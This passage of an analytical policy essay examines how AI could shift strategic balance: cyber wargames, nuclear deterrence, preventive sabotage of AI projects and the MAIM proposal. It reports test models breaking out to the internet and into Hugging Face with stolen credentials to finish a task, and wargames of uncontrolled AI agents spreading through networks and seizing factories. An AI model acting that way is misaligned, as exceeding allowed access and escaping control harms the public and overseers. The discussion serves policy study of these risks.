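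Even a fully successful strike of this kind would leave the victim with aircraft, ships, the ability to impose sanctions and possibly nuclear weapons. Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power is a separate question.

Anyone would probably also struggle to carry out a disarming strike soon. According to Sulmeyer, most cyber operations have remained tactical because attackers have struggled to predict their effects, work within complicated secrecy rules and assemble enough experts for sophisticated attacks at scale. Sulmeyer expects AI to change all three problems, though not equally, and to make cyber operations much more useful strategically. AI agents could plausibly relieve the shortage of experts fairly quickly. Predicting effects looks harder, because a disarming strike has to work against nearly every system that could reply, including some the attacker has never seen. The attacker also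 cannot rehearse on the real networks without risking discovery. Soviet planners faced a similar uncertainty about missile silos.

The victim might have only vague notice of the rival's capability. According to *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, most assessments suggest that China has already matched the newest American models in cyber operations or will do so in slightly less than a year. American planners therefore can't be sure whether China already has the capability.

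Warning that a rival is using its AI may be no better. Lee argues in *Dark models* (2026) that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish. Booz Allen, a contractor that sells cyber services, mentions one possible early case in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026). Suspected Chinese actors had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August 2026.

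### Three moves against American ports

*Red Kraken* describes an exercise that CSIS held on 21 July 2026 to test a less extreme attack. Members of both parties from two House committees played the American government. An AI agent, also named Red Kraken, played China. It had been trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations.

The scenario begins in the summer of 2027. Chinese forces have effectively quarantined Taiwan during a huge military exercise, and American intelligence has detected preparations for cyberattacks on the transport networks that the United States would need to mobilise. Each side had a limited number of tokens to divide among ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports, airports and freight rail, and five concerned data and AI, such as stolen login details, manipulated sensors and the software that plans shipments. A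 side won a target if it had three more tokens there than its opponent.

| Move | American defence | Red Kraken's attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spread across transport and AI systems | Concentrated on West Coast ports, with disruption for roughly three to five days |
| 2 | Concentrated on major transport hubs | Ports again, plus logistics software and the IT services that connect shippers, ports and the government |
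| 3 | Still spread over many targets | Undefended AI software that forecasts demand and schedules cargo |

The first attack gained China time. It did no permanent damage, and rail and aviation kept operating, but a few days' delay at a port can hold up troops and ammunition. It can also occupy senior officials while they work out whether the attack is a signal, preparation for war or the start of a war.

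The game's rules explain part of this result. Suppose each side has 30 tokens and the defender puts three on every target. An attacker who can see this needs six tokens to win a target, so it can win five of the ten. Red Kraken moved after the Americans and learned from their choices, so it was likely to find the gaps. Real attackers often have the same advantage, as Wohlstetter pointed out about Soviet bombers. The estimate of three to five days came from the game, not from a test of any port. The players also had strategic warning, so the exercise did not show how they would have coped without it.

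An attack on this scale might never lead to open war. The organisers of another Taiwan simulation said Washington should prepare for attacks that disrupt civilian services and put pressure on Taiwan without triggering a military conflict (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Recent Taiwan simulation highlights US cyberdefense gaps against China, experts warn*). *The Cyber Gap*, a Council on Foreign Relations report by Ferren, Segal and Doshi (September 2026), concludes that the United States currently lacks both the defences and the credible deterrent to deal with Chinese hacking.

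Military command and some means of retaliation would have to survive a larger attack. So would the ports, power and water that the armed forces share with civilians. If the attacker had also changed a port's data, as Red Kraken tried to do in the third move, the operators would still have to find out which records were false after restarting the cranes. If the intruder had been altering records for 30 days and the company kept only 14 days of backups, every backup would contain false records too.

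### A preventive attack on the AI industry

The victim of such a surprise may well be the country that is ahead in AI. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* summarises an argument by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang about superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important field. They expect great powers to fear for their survival if a rival develops it alone, and therefore to stop that rival with cyberattacks on its data centres or physical strikes on its computing and energy infrastructure.

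Some parts of an AI industry would survive an attack much better than others. Model weights are files, so a copy stored elsewhere would survive the destruction of the data centre that trained the model. Chips, buildings and power equipment are much harder to duplicate. If an attack destroyed eight of a country's ten equal data centres, the country could still have all its models, but it would have only a fifth of the capacity to run them.

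The country might then have to stop training new models and use its remaining chips for its most urgent work, which would likely include cyber defence. In all four runs of RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, at least some players argued that defending against AI-enabled cyberattacks would probably require AI, and they wanted a plan for continuing to develop it under attack. Hospitals, banks and the armed forces might all want the same chips, so somebody would have to decide who gets them, preferably before the attack.

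During recovery, engineers might reload saved models onto surviving machines within days, but replacing a large data centre could take years. Even reloading the models would fail if the surviving data centres relied on the same damaged power grid.

A government might get better warning of this kind of attack, because the attacker would be reacting to events in the government's own country. It could watch for threats from abroad and ask its own companies how close they were to a breakthrough. But the companies' answers may be hard to check, and a rival may act on a mistaken belief. Mitre warned that perceptions of whether AGI is feasible and what advantage it would give could become as important as the technology itself.

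*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND game that explored this uncertainty. In the game, China announces a $200 billion effort to achieve AGI within twelve months, while an American company claims to have achieved it already and asks Washington for immediate support. Across six runs, according to Girven, players needed a credible way to verify technical claims, better arrangements for working with AI companies and the ability to act quickly.

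If American officials could not tell whether an American company's claim was true, Chinese officials would probably know even less. They might attack to stop an advance that did not exist, and the United States could make the same mistake about China. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene to stop Chinese development.

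### A shift in power with no attack

A rival could also gain a large advantage without attacking anyone. Mitre noted that in military history, the ability to adopt a technology has mattered more than inventing it first. A country that uses AI across its armed forces might gain an advantage in, for example, finding hidden forces or coordinating large numbers of cheap weapons. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper based partly on interviews with senior security leaders, considers not only military force but also the resources that support national power and how well a state can understand events and adapt.

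Such a shift could build up gradually through economic growth. Suppose two countries have equal economies, and AI raises one's growth to 10 percent a year while the other continues at 3 percent. After one year the leader's economy is about 7 percent larger, which might look like an ordinary boom. After ten years it is 93 percent larger. If both spend the same share of income on defence, the leader's military budget is then almost double its rival's, though neither country has done anything that would normally justify retaliation.

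A surprise from a rival's AI would produce plenty of signs, but none would clearly call for an emergency response. CNAS wants a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and detect when frontier systems pass important performance thresholds. This could give earlier warning than economic statistics, but it would be less helpful if two countries had similar models and one made better use of them.

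Trying to catch up quickly also has risks, because a government that rushes to adopt AI in response to a rival could disrupt its own economy and society. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) reports on 26 RAND games held between April 2025 and May 2026, with players from government, business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could rapidly displace whole categories of workers, and that existing safety nets might not cope. The games were about disruption in general, not a Chinese advance, and the warnings are players' judgments rather than measurements.

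To get through such a period, a country would need to keep collecting taxes, supporting people who lose their jobs and holding its alliances together. It would also need enough skilled people, computing power and public support to adopt the technology later. Riding out an attack has no close equivalent here, because there may be no moment when the damage stops and a response can begin. Recovery might mean catching up or learning to live safely as the weaker country.

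### Harm by AI systems that no state controls

Small versions of the last case have already happened. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that models in a cybersecurity test had found a way onto the internet. According to CSIS, they combined stolen credentials with previously unknown software flaws to break into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. They did this to complete the test. Mapping Ignorance's *The 'WarGames' problem* (2026) describes a "hacking spree" by well-known AI agents that year, but its headline states that agents "don't go rogue". In one sense the models that broke into Hugging Face had not gone rogue, since they were pursuing a task people had given them. But no state had ordered the intrusion, and the company running the test had not intended it.

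A government may depend on the developer to tell it about such an incident. If a company took months to detect or report an intrusion by its own agents, a government relying on that report could do nothing in the meantime. A hostile state would have far more reason than a company to keep quiet.

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise used a much worse scenario. Smith and colleagues ran it four times over two months, starting in the spring of 2025. The first briefing described a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, water and power that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were happening around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the story, players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack, were spreading across the world's networks and had begun to take over factories. The agents had no known motives and did not communicate.

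In the first turn, the players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent a Chinese move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the players might want China in an international coalition. If the cause was a rogue AI agent, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time.

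Some steps made sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. An invented example shows how sure officials should be before punishing China. Suppose that punishment is worth 40 if China is guilty and −200 if it is innocent, while the defensive steps are worth 20 in either case. If *p* is the chance that China is guilty, punishment has an expected value of 240*p* − 200, which is more than 20 only when *p* is above about 92 percent.

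But players also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive and preventive action, even if it was disruptive. This resembles the fear that Schelling described, except that here the opponent might not exist.

In the second turn every group wanted to attack the agents, but none was sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which could also damage the equipment the players were trying to save. Every group also wanted a private channel to China and backups for essential systems such as finance, food and health care. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks needed to organise any of this. Players also doubted that the government could shut down selected machines, because private companies owned many of them and some had come from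 abroad.

Of the 50 players across the four runs, only 17 were current or former government officials. The other 33 were analysts at RAND and elsewhere, so the results are not a reliable guide to how a real cabinet would vote. The scenario's most uncertain assumption was that AI agents could spread worldwide and keep control of the machines they had entered. The finding about attribution depends much less on that assumption, because it came from the first turn, when players did not yet know the cause.

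Nuclear deterrence is little help against a runaway AI agent, which has no cities to threaten and may have no one able to negotiate on its behalf. Its developer could be held legally responsible, but that would not stop copies already running elsewhere.

Criminals could create a similar problem with AI that works as intended. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes three sessions in which senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the first turn, criminals were using a fictional government-backed model for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safety limits, and anyone could download its weights. The ministers lost the leverage they had over the first model. Even if they repaired every damaged network, criminals could use the same model to attack again.

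## Do nuclear forces already limit what an AI breakthrough could win?

A country that lost its ports, its data centres or its lead in AI might still have its nuclear weapons. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that these weapons would severely limit what a rival could gain from AI. He thinks a state that can still destroy some of an attacker's cities is very dangerous to invade, even for an attacker with swarms of AI-controlled drones, and can resist demands on matters it considers vital. He applies this argument to anything from today's AI to superintelligence.

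The main example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy, less than half of South Korea's population and 7 percent of America's. Before nuclear weapons, a country like that would have needed a powerful ally to survive a determined attack. Now its own nuclear forces make it fairly safe from invasion, and it keeps building more weapons despite the much larger American arsenal. Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea. If that advantage gives them so little influence, a country whose economy doubled or tripled thanks to AI might not gain much power over a nuclear-armed rival.

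Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the outcome. The auction can still end in disaster, particularly over something that matters greatly to both sides, such as Taiwan.

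### Why Fearon doubts that AI could disarm a nuclear power

AI could overcome this limit only if it let its owner destroy nearly all of an opponent's nuclear weapons before launch, or stop nearly all of them afterwards.

To carry out a disarming strike, an attacker would have to hit submarines, truck-mounted missiles, bombers and hidden stocks of warheads at almost the same moment. That takes thousands of steps by sensors, weapons, software and people. Engineers can find and fix faults in an air traffic system, which is also very complicated, because it runs every day, but nobody can rehearse a disarming strike on the real target. Fearon therefore doubts that even a superintelligent system could reliably estimate the chance of success.

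If the operation has 1,000 independent steps that must all succeed, and each works 99.99 percent of the time, the whole operation succeeds about 90 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, it succeeds only about 37 percent of the time. Planners would need thousands of realistic trials of each step to tell these two cases apart. They could add backups, but these would not help against a mistake that affects all of them, such as a wrong count of the submarines at sea.

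Fearon thinks near-perfect missile defence is even harder. Hypersonic missiles and weapons that travel partly in orbit can change course unpredictably, and cheap decoys multiply the objects a defence has to track. A nuclear weapon also doesn't have to arrive by missile. Smugglers bring huge quantities of drugs across guarded borders, and Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields. A state that feared a perfect missile shield could try to hide small nuclear devices in its rival's cities, or release underwater drones near its ports. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, partly because it is concerned about American missile defence. These options would help preserve deterrence, but they could also start a war, for example if police found a foreign nuclear bomb in a warehouse.

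A cyberattack on a country's command system would probably disable it only temporarily. The attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered. Fearon expects nuclear states to respond by air-gapping their systems (physically disconnecting them from outside networks) more strictly. Where they have to use radio, they could combine strong encryption with printed tables of random codes.

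Fearon has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the officers in charge, though he suspects that nuclear weapons would then be a minor part of the problem. He calls this kind of argument "AGI Calvinball", after a comic-strip game whose players invent the rules as they go. If AI can do anything, no policy can help, so he prefers to ask what even a superintelligence could not do. For example, it could not predict an attack's route if a general had chosen it in private by tossing a coin.

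In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) object that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. This is a good reason not to treat Fearon's list of countermeasures as complete. But planners can't choose between decoys, more submarines and better codes if the threat is unspecified, so the useful test is whether anyone can describe a plausible way to disarm a nuclear power.

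### Can a computer combine all the clues?

Most such descriptions begin with AI that combines data from satellites, sonar, intercepted signals and spies to locate every weapon. RAND researcher Edward Geist argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that this task may be impossible for any computer. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025) explains his two reasons.

Some of the data will be wrong, because sensors fail and enemies plant false information. The computer needs a theory of which data to ignore, and it can't get that theory from the same data.

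The other reason is computational complexity, or how fast the work grows as a problem gets bigger. Suppose a satellite photographs 20 similar trucks and photographs them again an hour later. There are about 2.4 billion billion ways to match the trucks in the first picture to those in the second. A good program can immediately rule out most of these, such as any that would require a truck to drive 500 kilometres in an hour. But with more sensors, observation times and decoys, the work can grow faster than any increase in computing power. If the trucks move every night, the program has to finish before they move again for its answer to be useful.

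Lin admires the book but notes two limits to this argument. The argument applies to the worst case, and the cases commanders face may be easier. An approximate answer may also be good enough and need far less computing. For example, an attacker who can narrow a truck's position to a few square kilometres can cover the area with a nuclear explosion. Winter-Levy, who broadly agrees with Fearon, was also unsure about going as far as Geist.

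Geist's point about deception seems stronger than the claim that the problem is impossible to compute, because a defender can deliberately make the problem harder. It can test decoys against copies of its own missiles and use AI to improve the decoys, while the attacker has to guess what it is looking at.

### How AI might disarm one anyway

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that disarming strikes have been out of reach because of cost, not physics. By the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford several enormous projects at once.

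One project would search for submarines. A moving submarine can leave a faint wake on the surface, which radar satellites may detect in some conditions. Lidar, which measures distance with pulses of light, could find submarines within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. Satellites would catch only glimpses, so underwater drones would follow each submarine after a satellite found it. Winter-Levy thinks finding and following submarines would remain very hard. The search area is tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks most radar, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. Drones also run out of power, and a defender can confuse them by playing recordings of submarines underwater.

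The same radar satellites could track truck-mounted missiles at night and through cloud. This task suits AI better, since the United States probably already collects more images and signals than its analysts can examine. Even an approximate location for each truck would help, because a smaller search area would take fewer warheads to destroy. However, the defender has cheap countermeasures, including nets over roads, decoy trucks and faster driving.

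Interceptors would then have to stop whatever survived. In Pimpale's example, stopping a $1 million missile takes a $10 million interceptor. Building more interceptors would make sense if AI cut their cost to $100,000 each, but that is a hundredfold cut. Pimpale expects a tenfold cut, which would leave each interceptor costing as much as a missile, and decoys would still favour the side with the missiles.

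Even a tenfold cut may be optimistic. Pimpale cites the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research and administration, which are mostly office work, make up between about half and 70 percent of spending. If AI made all of this free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold cut would also require much cheaper manufacturing and parts. Pimpale thinks this is possible because design and testing often account for most of a part's price. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000 even though its components may cost only a few thousand.

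Missile defence would also require a daunting number of interceptors. A longer study, Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, suggests about 100,000 in orbit and thousands on the ground. The United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with about a 55 percent chance of success. Interceptors in orbit spend most of their time over the wrong part of the world, so many are needed to stop even one missile. An online essay, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, estimates that reliably destroying a single North Korean Hwasong-18 would take more than 1,600. At that rate, 100,000 could stop about 60 such missiles launched together from one area, and far fewer of the faster modern types.

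Finally, the attacker would try to delay the order to retaliate. Missiles from submarines near the coast could reach inland targets in under ten minutes, while leaders might need 15 minutes or more to assess the attack and respond. Cyberattacks could corrupt the warning data, and an assassination could leave officers unsure who was in charge. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that autonomous weapons might strike command centres and nuclear weapons especially quickly. Winter-Levy expects cyberattacks to delay retaliation but not prevent it altogether. The American command system has more than 150 parts, and some countries' command bunkers lie 700 metres underground.

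Pimpale considers a peacetime attack the most feasible, because most missiles, bombers and submarines would then be at known bases. The attacker would have to find only a handful of submarines at sea. Wohlstetter saw the same problem in the 1950s, when planners counted on bombers that would not be ready on an ordinary day. A crisis would give leaders a stronger motive to attack, but the defender would respond to it by sending its trucks and submarines out of their bases, which would make the attack harder.

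### A century of research in ten years

Nuclear forces last for decades, so an advance that looks remote today might arrive while they are still in service. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times as fast. By 2040, scientists would have made a century's progress. The last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines would not yet have deployed, but sensing technology would be fifty years ahead of where planners had expected it to be when the submarines retired.

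The general problem, according to Generous and colleagues, is that AI is widening the gap between the pace of science and the pace of defence programmes. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. Even modest changes to nuclear warheads usually take a decade.

The tenfold speed-up is an assumption, and experiments could make it much smaller. If half of the research time goes to sea trials that AI can't shorten, doing the other half ten times as fast makes the whole only 1.8 times as fast, so ten years would bring 18 years of progress. Pimpale accepts that experiments would eventually limit the speed of research. The attacker would also have to build and deploy the new sensors, while the defender could change patrol routes and add decoys without waiting for a new submarine.

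Still, the defender may not know that it needs to act. A country cannot easily hide 100,000 interceptors, although Pimpale suggests disguising orbital weapons as data centres in space. But better software for analysing existing satellite images could remain completely secret, because it would need no new satellites or launches that a rival could notice. The defender might get no warning that its trucks had become easy to find.

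A country may respond slowly even to a visible threat. The US Navy tracked Soviet submarines well at times between the 1960s and the 1980s. The submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, and the Soviet navy was slow to adapt. But Winter-Levy says the Americans never tracked them well enough for a disarming strike.

Generous and colleagues doubt that changes to existing weapons would always keep up. They would rather the United States have many different ways to retaliate ready, including some it has developed but chosen not to deploy. They acknowledge that this could set off an arms race.

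### How sure would an attacker need to be?

The two sides disagree less about physics than about how quickly attacker and defender could build and adapt, and how much risk an attacker would accept. Pimpale relies on known technologies, and Fearon accepts that AI could make a first strike more effective against today's forces. Their main physical disagreement is about submarines. Winter-Levy cites a study in which Tom Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

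The table shows what different success rates would mean against 600 warheads, roughly China's total.

| Destroyed before launch | Survivors intercepted | Warheads expected to arrive | Chance that none arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | None | 60 | Almost zero |
| 90% | 90% | 6 | 0.2% |
| 99% | 90% | 0.6 | 55% |
| 99% | 99% | 0.06 | 94% |

These figures assume that each warhead survives or is destroyed independently. In practice, all the warheads on one submarine would survive or sink together. If the average number of surviving warheads stayed the same, the attack would therefore destroy every warhead more often, but many more warheads would survive when it failed.

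Many academic strategists think the second row is hardly better than the first, because almost no gain would justify suffering six nuclear explosions. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been US government policy, reply that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Winter-Levy points out that engineering can't settle this question, because it depends on what leaders value and what is at stake.

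The academic view seems much more convincing in peacetime. Leaders who attacked would be risking cities they could keep by not attacking. But if they thought a nuclear war was about to begin anyway, they might accept even a poor chance of reducing the damage. Fearon also considers mutual fear during a crisis more dangerous than a planned attack, and Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states "quick on the trigger".

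States may also weaken their own safeguards in response to these fears. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, suggest that a government might let more people order a launch, or build a system that fires automatically unless someone cancels the launch at regular intervals. It might even threaten to cause a nuclear winter by exploding a hidden stockpile on its own territory, which no missile defence could stop. Like the advance authority that Eisenhower gave his commanders, these measures would raise the risk of an accidental war. AI could therefore make nuclear war more likely even if it never makes a disarming strike possible.

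### Do nuclear weapons only buy time?

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes a position between Fearon's and Pimpale's. It considers a disarming strike unlikely to succeed alone, but more plausible when combined with missile defence. A nuclear arsenal therefore gives some time to a country that has fallen behind, but that time is useful only if the country can develop its own AI.

On this view, China is probably safe. An attacker would be too unsure of success to strike, and China could use the delay to improve its AI and nuclear forces, which would create more uncertainty and delay. Russia has a large arsenal but almost no capacity to compete in AI. Its rivals might simply outgrow it until its government collapsed, as the Soviet Union's did. Smaller nuclear powers are the most exposed because they have fewer warheads and often depend on larger states, as North Korea depends on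 China for coal and food.

A leading state could also take what it wanted in small steps, none of them worth a nuclear war. It might first build overwhelming conventional forces around Taiwan, then use propaganda to convince Chinese officials that fighting would be hopeless. This is dangerous because nobody knows in advance which step will provoke retaliation. Leaders have sometimes tolerated serious losses and at other times reacted violently to minor insults.

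The Soviet example supports only part of this argument. The Soviet Union collapsed for many reasons besides its arms race with a richer rival. Russia kept its nuclear weapons afterwards, and no foreign army occupied it. A nuclear state that misses out on AI could become poor and lose most of its influence abroad, but conquering it would be much harder unless its arsenal had become vulnerable.

Fearon concludes that fear of a sudden "wonder weapon", the first AI security problem Mitre described to senators, does not justify an intensive arms race or a preemptive attack. This conclusion is well supported for the next several years, because a disarming strike would need hardware that nobody has built. It is less certain for the 2040s, when many weapons now being planned will still be in service.

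### What nuclear threats cannot prevent

A nuclear threat works only if the opponent believes it, and few would believe a threat to destroy cities over a small harm. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten the survival of the United States. Goldstein and Salib expect the same of most conflicts involving AI. They doubt, for example, that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

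The same problem applies to theft and to limited cyberattacks, such as one that closes a port for three days. Stolen model weights could save a rival years of work, but a government that launched nuclear missiles in response would be inviting its own destruction. A gradual loss of economic and military power might do more damage than either, but there would be no single act to punish.

Retaliation also requires knowing whom to retaliate against. Satellites can detect a missile launch, and scientists can study the debris from a nuclear explosion to work out who made the bomb. Generous and colleagues worry that AI could help create weapons that are much harder to trace, such as a biological agent that takes a long time to cause symptoms. AI could also produce false evidence implicating someone else.

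Fearon is most worried about individuals and small groups. If AI let anyone design and release a deadly, highly infectious pathogen, he thinks more than one of the world's eight billion people would obviously try. Such a person may have no territory to threaten and may not care about surviving. The United States and China might cooperate to keep such weapons away from small groups, as the United States and the Soviet Union did to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. But AI that helps design pathogens can also help design medicines, so controls would be much harder to agree on and enforce. Fearon also expects AI to spread distrust through more effective propaganda. Nuclear weapons can't stop that, and he thinks states would struggle to limit it by cooperating.

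A runaway AI agent has no cities for an opponent to threaten, and even enormous losses might not deter it. One reader of *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggested that an AI could accept losing 99 percent of its own side because the surviving copies could rebuild the rest.

### Countries without nuclear weapons

Fearon's argument is much less reassuring for most countries, which have no nuclear weapons. He accepts that AI could help an attacker take territory from a non-nuclear opponent, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. He guesses that AI will generally favour defenders once both sides have it, because attackers have to cross open ground under better surveillance and more accurate fire. A country without similar technology could not count on that advantage against an AI-equipped attacker.

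Some of these countries have a nuclear-armed ally, but the ally would have to risk its own cities to protect them. Its promise to do so is harder to believe when the attack is smaller. Goldstein and Salib warn that a state with a large lead in AI could fight and win wars over such countries while avoiding an invasion of any nuclear power. Some governments might respond by seeking nuclear weapons, which Fearon thinks AI could make easier to build.

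Countries could also protect their conventional forces the way nuclear states protect missiles. Fearon recommends this for the United States and its partners in the western Pacific, where Chinese missiles already threaten fixed bases. Submarines, bombers and truck-mounted launchers carrying ordinary missiles would be much harder to destroy in a surprise attack. But a country would have to buy them years in advance, probably before it knew which AI advance they would have to survive.

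## Should a state ride out a rival's AI breakthrough or threaten to sabotage it?

A government can prepare to absorb the damage from a rival's AI breakthrough and recover, as RAND wanted the bomber force to do, or it can threaten to sabotage a rival's most dangerous AI projects before they succeed. Researchers have proposed both approaches since 2025, and proponents of each cite the Cold War as a precedent.

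### What AGI Rideout would have the United States do

Frelinger and Mueller worry about both AGI itself and what governments expect from it. If leaders believe that the first state to achieve AGI will hold an overwhelming and lasting advantage, they may race for it whatever the consequences. Rideout is meant to avoid disaster on the way to AGI and leave later American leaders with as many options as possible, rather than to win that race or slow it down.

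According to *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous review posted on a blog, Frelinger and Mueller think that a policy of sprinting to AGI relies on too many assumptions at once: that the United States gets there first, that the benefits arrive quickly, that they last, that rivals don't attack beforehand, and that society copes with the disruption. Each may be reasonable alone, but if each had an independent 80 percent chance of being right, the chance that all five are right would be only about a third.

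Rideout suits a world in which the benefits of AGI spread gradually, organisations are slow to use it and close followers catch up. A country that survived a rival's first advantage could then recover from it. The reviewer's main objection is that AI might improve itself so fast that the country fell further behind while trying to recover. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) similarly distinguishes early leads that fade from those that reinforce themselves.

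According to the reviewer, the United States would harden, disperse and duplicate parts of its AI infrastructure, protect key people and develop AI-enabled defences. To respond faster, it would create a Strategic AI Response Agency and a National Intelligence Center for AI, which would watch foreign programmes for dangerous military uses. The plan also gives a coordinating role to the Strategic Capabilities Office, a Pentagon office that looks for new uses for existing weapons.

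The reviewer expects new agencies to bring procurement delays and turf disputes, and thinks the plan assumes more national coordination than a private industry is likely to accept. The second problem seems harder to solve. A company might pay for a backup site that keeps its customers online, but it has little reason to pay for one that mainly helps the country survive a war.

Frelinger and Mueller describe Rideout as "relatively low-cost", which the reviewer considers poorly supported. Spare data centres and tighter security take money, chips and engineers away from improving the models. If a country's effective computing power, counting both chips and better methods, doubles every six months, protective measures that used up 5 percent of it would set the country back about two weeks, while measures that used up 30 percent would set it back about three months. A country only a few months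 ahead of its rival could easily absorb the smaller delay but might lose most of its lead to the larger one.

Resilience might recoup part of its cost. RAND argues in a paper on the "AI pentathlon", its term for five overlapping races, that resilience could become a competitive advantage if damaging AI incidents become more common. A company whose service keeps running through an intrusion would win customers from one whose service fails.

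### Protection, threats and rewards

In a 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller grouped the ways to prevent an attack on an AGI project into three approaches. A government can protect the project so that an attack looks likely to fail. It can threaten to punish the attacker. It can also reassure and reward the rival, for example by sharing technology, so that peace looks better than attacking.

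A government has to pay for protection in advance, but keeps it even if the rival ignores or disbelieves everything the government says. A threat may cost little until someone tests it, but it works only if the rival believes it and fears the punishment. Reassurance also depends on the rival, which must trust the offer and value what it would lose by attacking.

Threats also require the government to know whom to punish. Mueller noted that a large missile strike would be obvious, but that a cyberattack, sabotage or an assassination might never be traced. A spare copy of a model is useful even if the government never learns who destroyed the original.

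Mitre and Mueller both think that leaders' beliefs about AGI could matter as much as the technology. Predd and colleagues found modest support for this in RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, where players who expected a first-mover advantage urged more aggressive responses.

Mazarr (2026), in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines protection with reassurance in a strategy called Resilient Equilibrium. It has four elements:

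1. The United States and China would formally promise not to preempt each other's AI progress, and would cooperate against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.
2. The United States would learn as much as it could about foreign AI programmes, and about accidents and misuse.
3. It would keep investing in AI so that it never fell decisively behind.
4. It would make its data centres harder to attack and prepare society as a whole for disruption, including by practising how to run essential services in a degraded state.

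Mazarr, a RAND political scientist, treats the fourth element as the most important. This ranking depends on a forecast that superintelligence will emerge unevenly, through many small steps. Scientists would still have to validate an AI system's discoveries, and factories would still have to make the products. No country would gain complete control in a single day. Meanwhile, smaller dangers would build up, such as a new pathogen, an attack on infrastructure or a model that escapes its developer's control. Few of these would come from another great power, so bombing a rival's data centres would do nothing about most of them.

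Mazarr accepts that one dramatic threshold on the way to superintelligence could upset this balance, and that the United States and China trust each other too little for promises alone to work. Delaney also doubts promises, because a country with unrivalled power would no longer face the outside pressure that normally makes governments keep their word. One idea is to build a ban on overthrowing foreign governments into the AI systems, but Delaney thinks the United States might refuse to bind itself so tightly.

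### MAIM and its ladder of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made the best-known case for threatening sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Their strategy also includes keeping advanced chips and other dangerous capabilities from spreading, and staying competitive in AI.

The argument for threatening sabotage starts with two outcomes a rival would fear. A state with sole control of superintelligence might develop new weapons faster than anyone else could respond. If it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger. No major power could accept either outcome, so any bid for AI dominance would be "met with preventive sabotage by its rivals". Knowing this, states would hesitate to make the bid.

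Sabotage could take many forms. Data Center Dynamics' *Former Google CEO suggests building data centers in remote locations* mentions espionage, blackmailed insiders who tamper with models, cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres or their suppliers. Delaney, who is partly extending the original proposal, arranges the options from mildest to most severe:

1. cyberattacks on training runs and data centres;
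2. sabotage that is hard to trace, such as hiring criminals to cut fibre-optic cables;
3. repeated assassinations of leading AI researchers;
4. conventional missile strikes on data centres and the power grid;
5. tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure;
6. nuclear explosions high above the country, which would destroy electronics over a wide area.

A ladder like this lets a state show how worried it is without starting a war. If China began with small acts of sabotage, the two governments would have time to negotiate before anyone fired a missile. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) want states to discuss the ladder openly, tie its steps to particularly dangerous activities and eventually let inspectors verify what each side is doing. They see MAIM as a way to get through a dangerous period until a more verifiable arrangement is ready.

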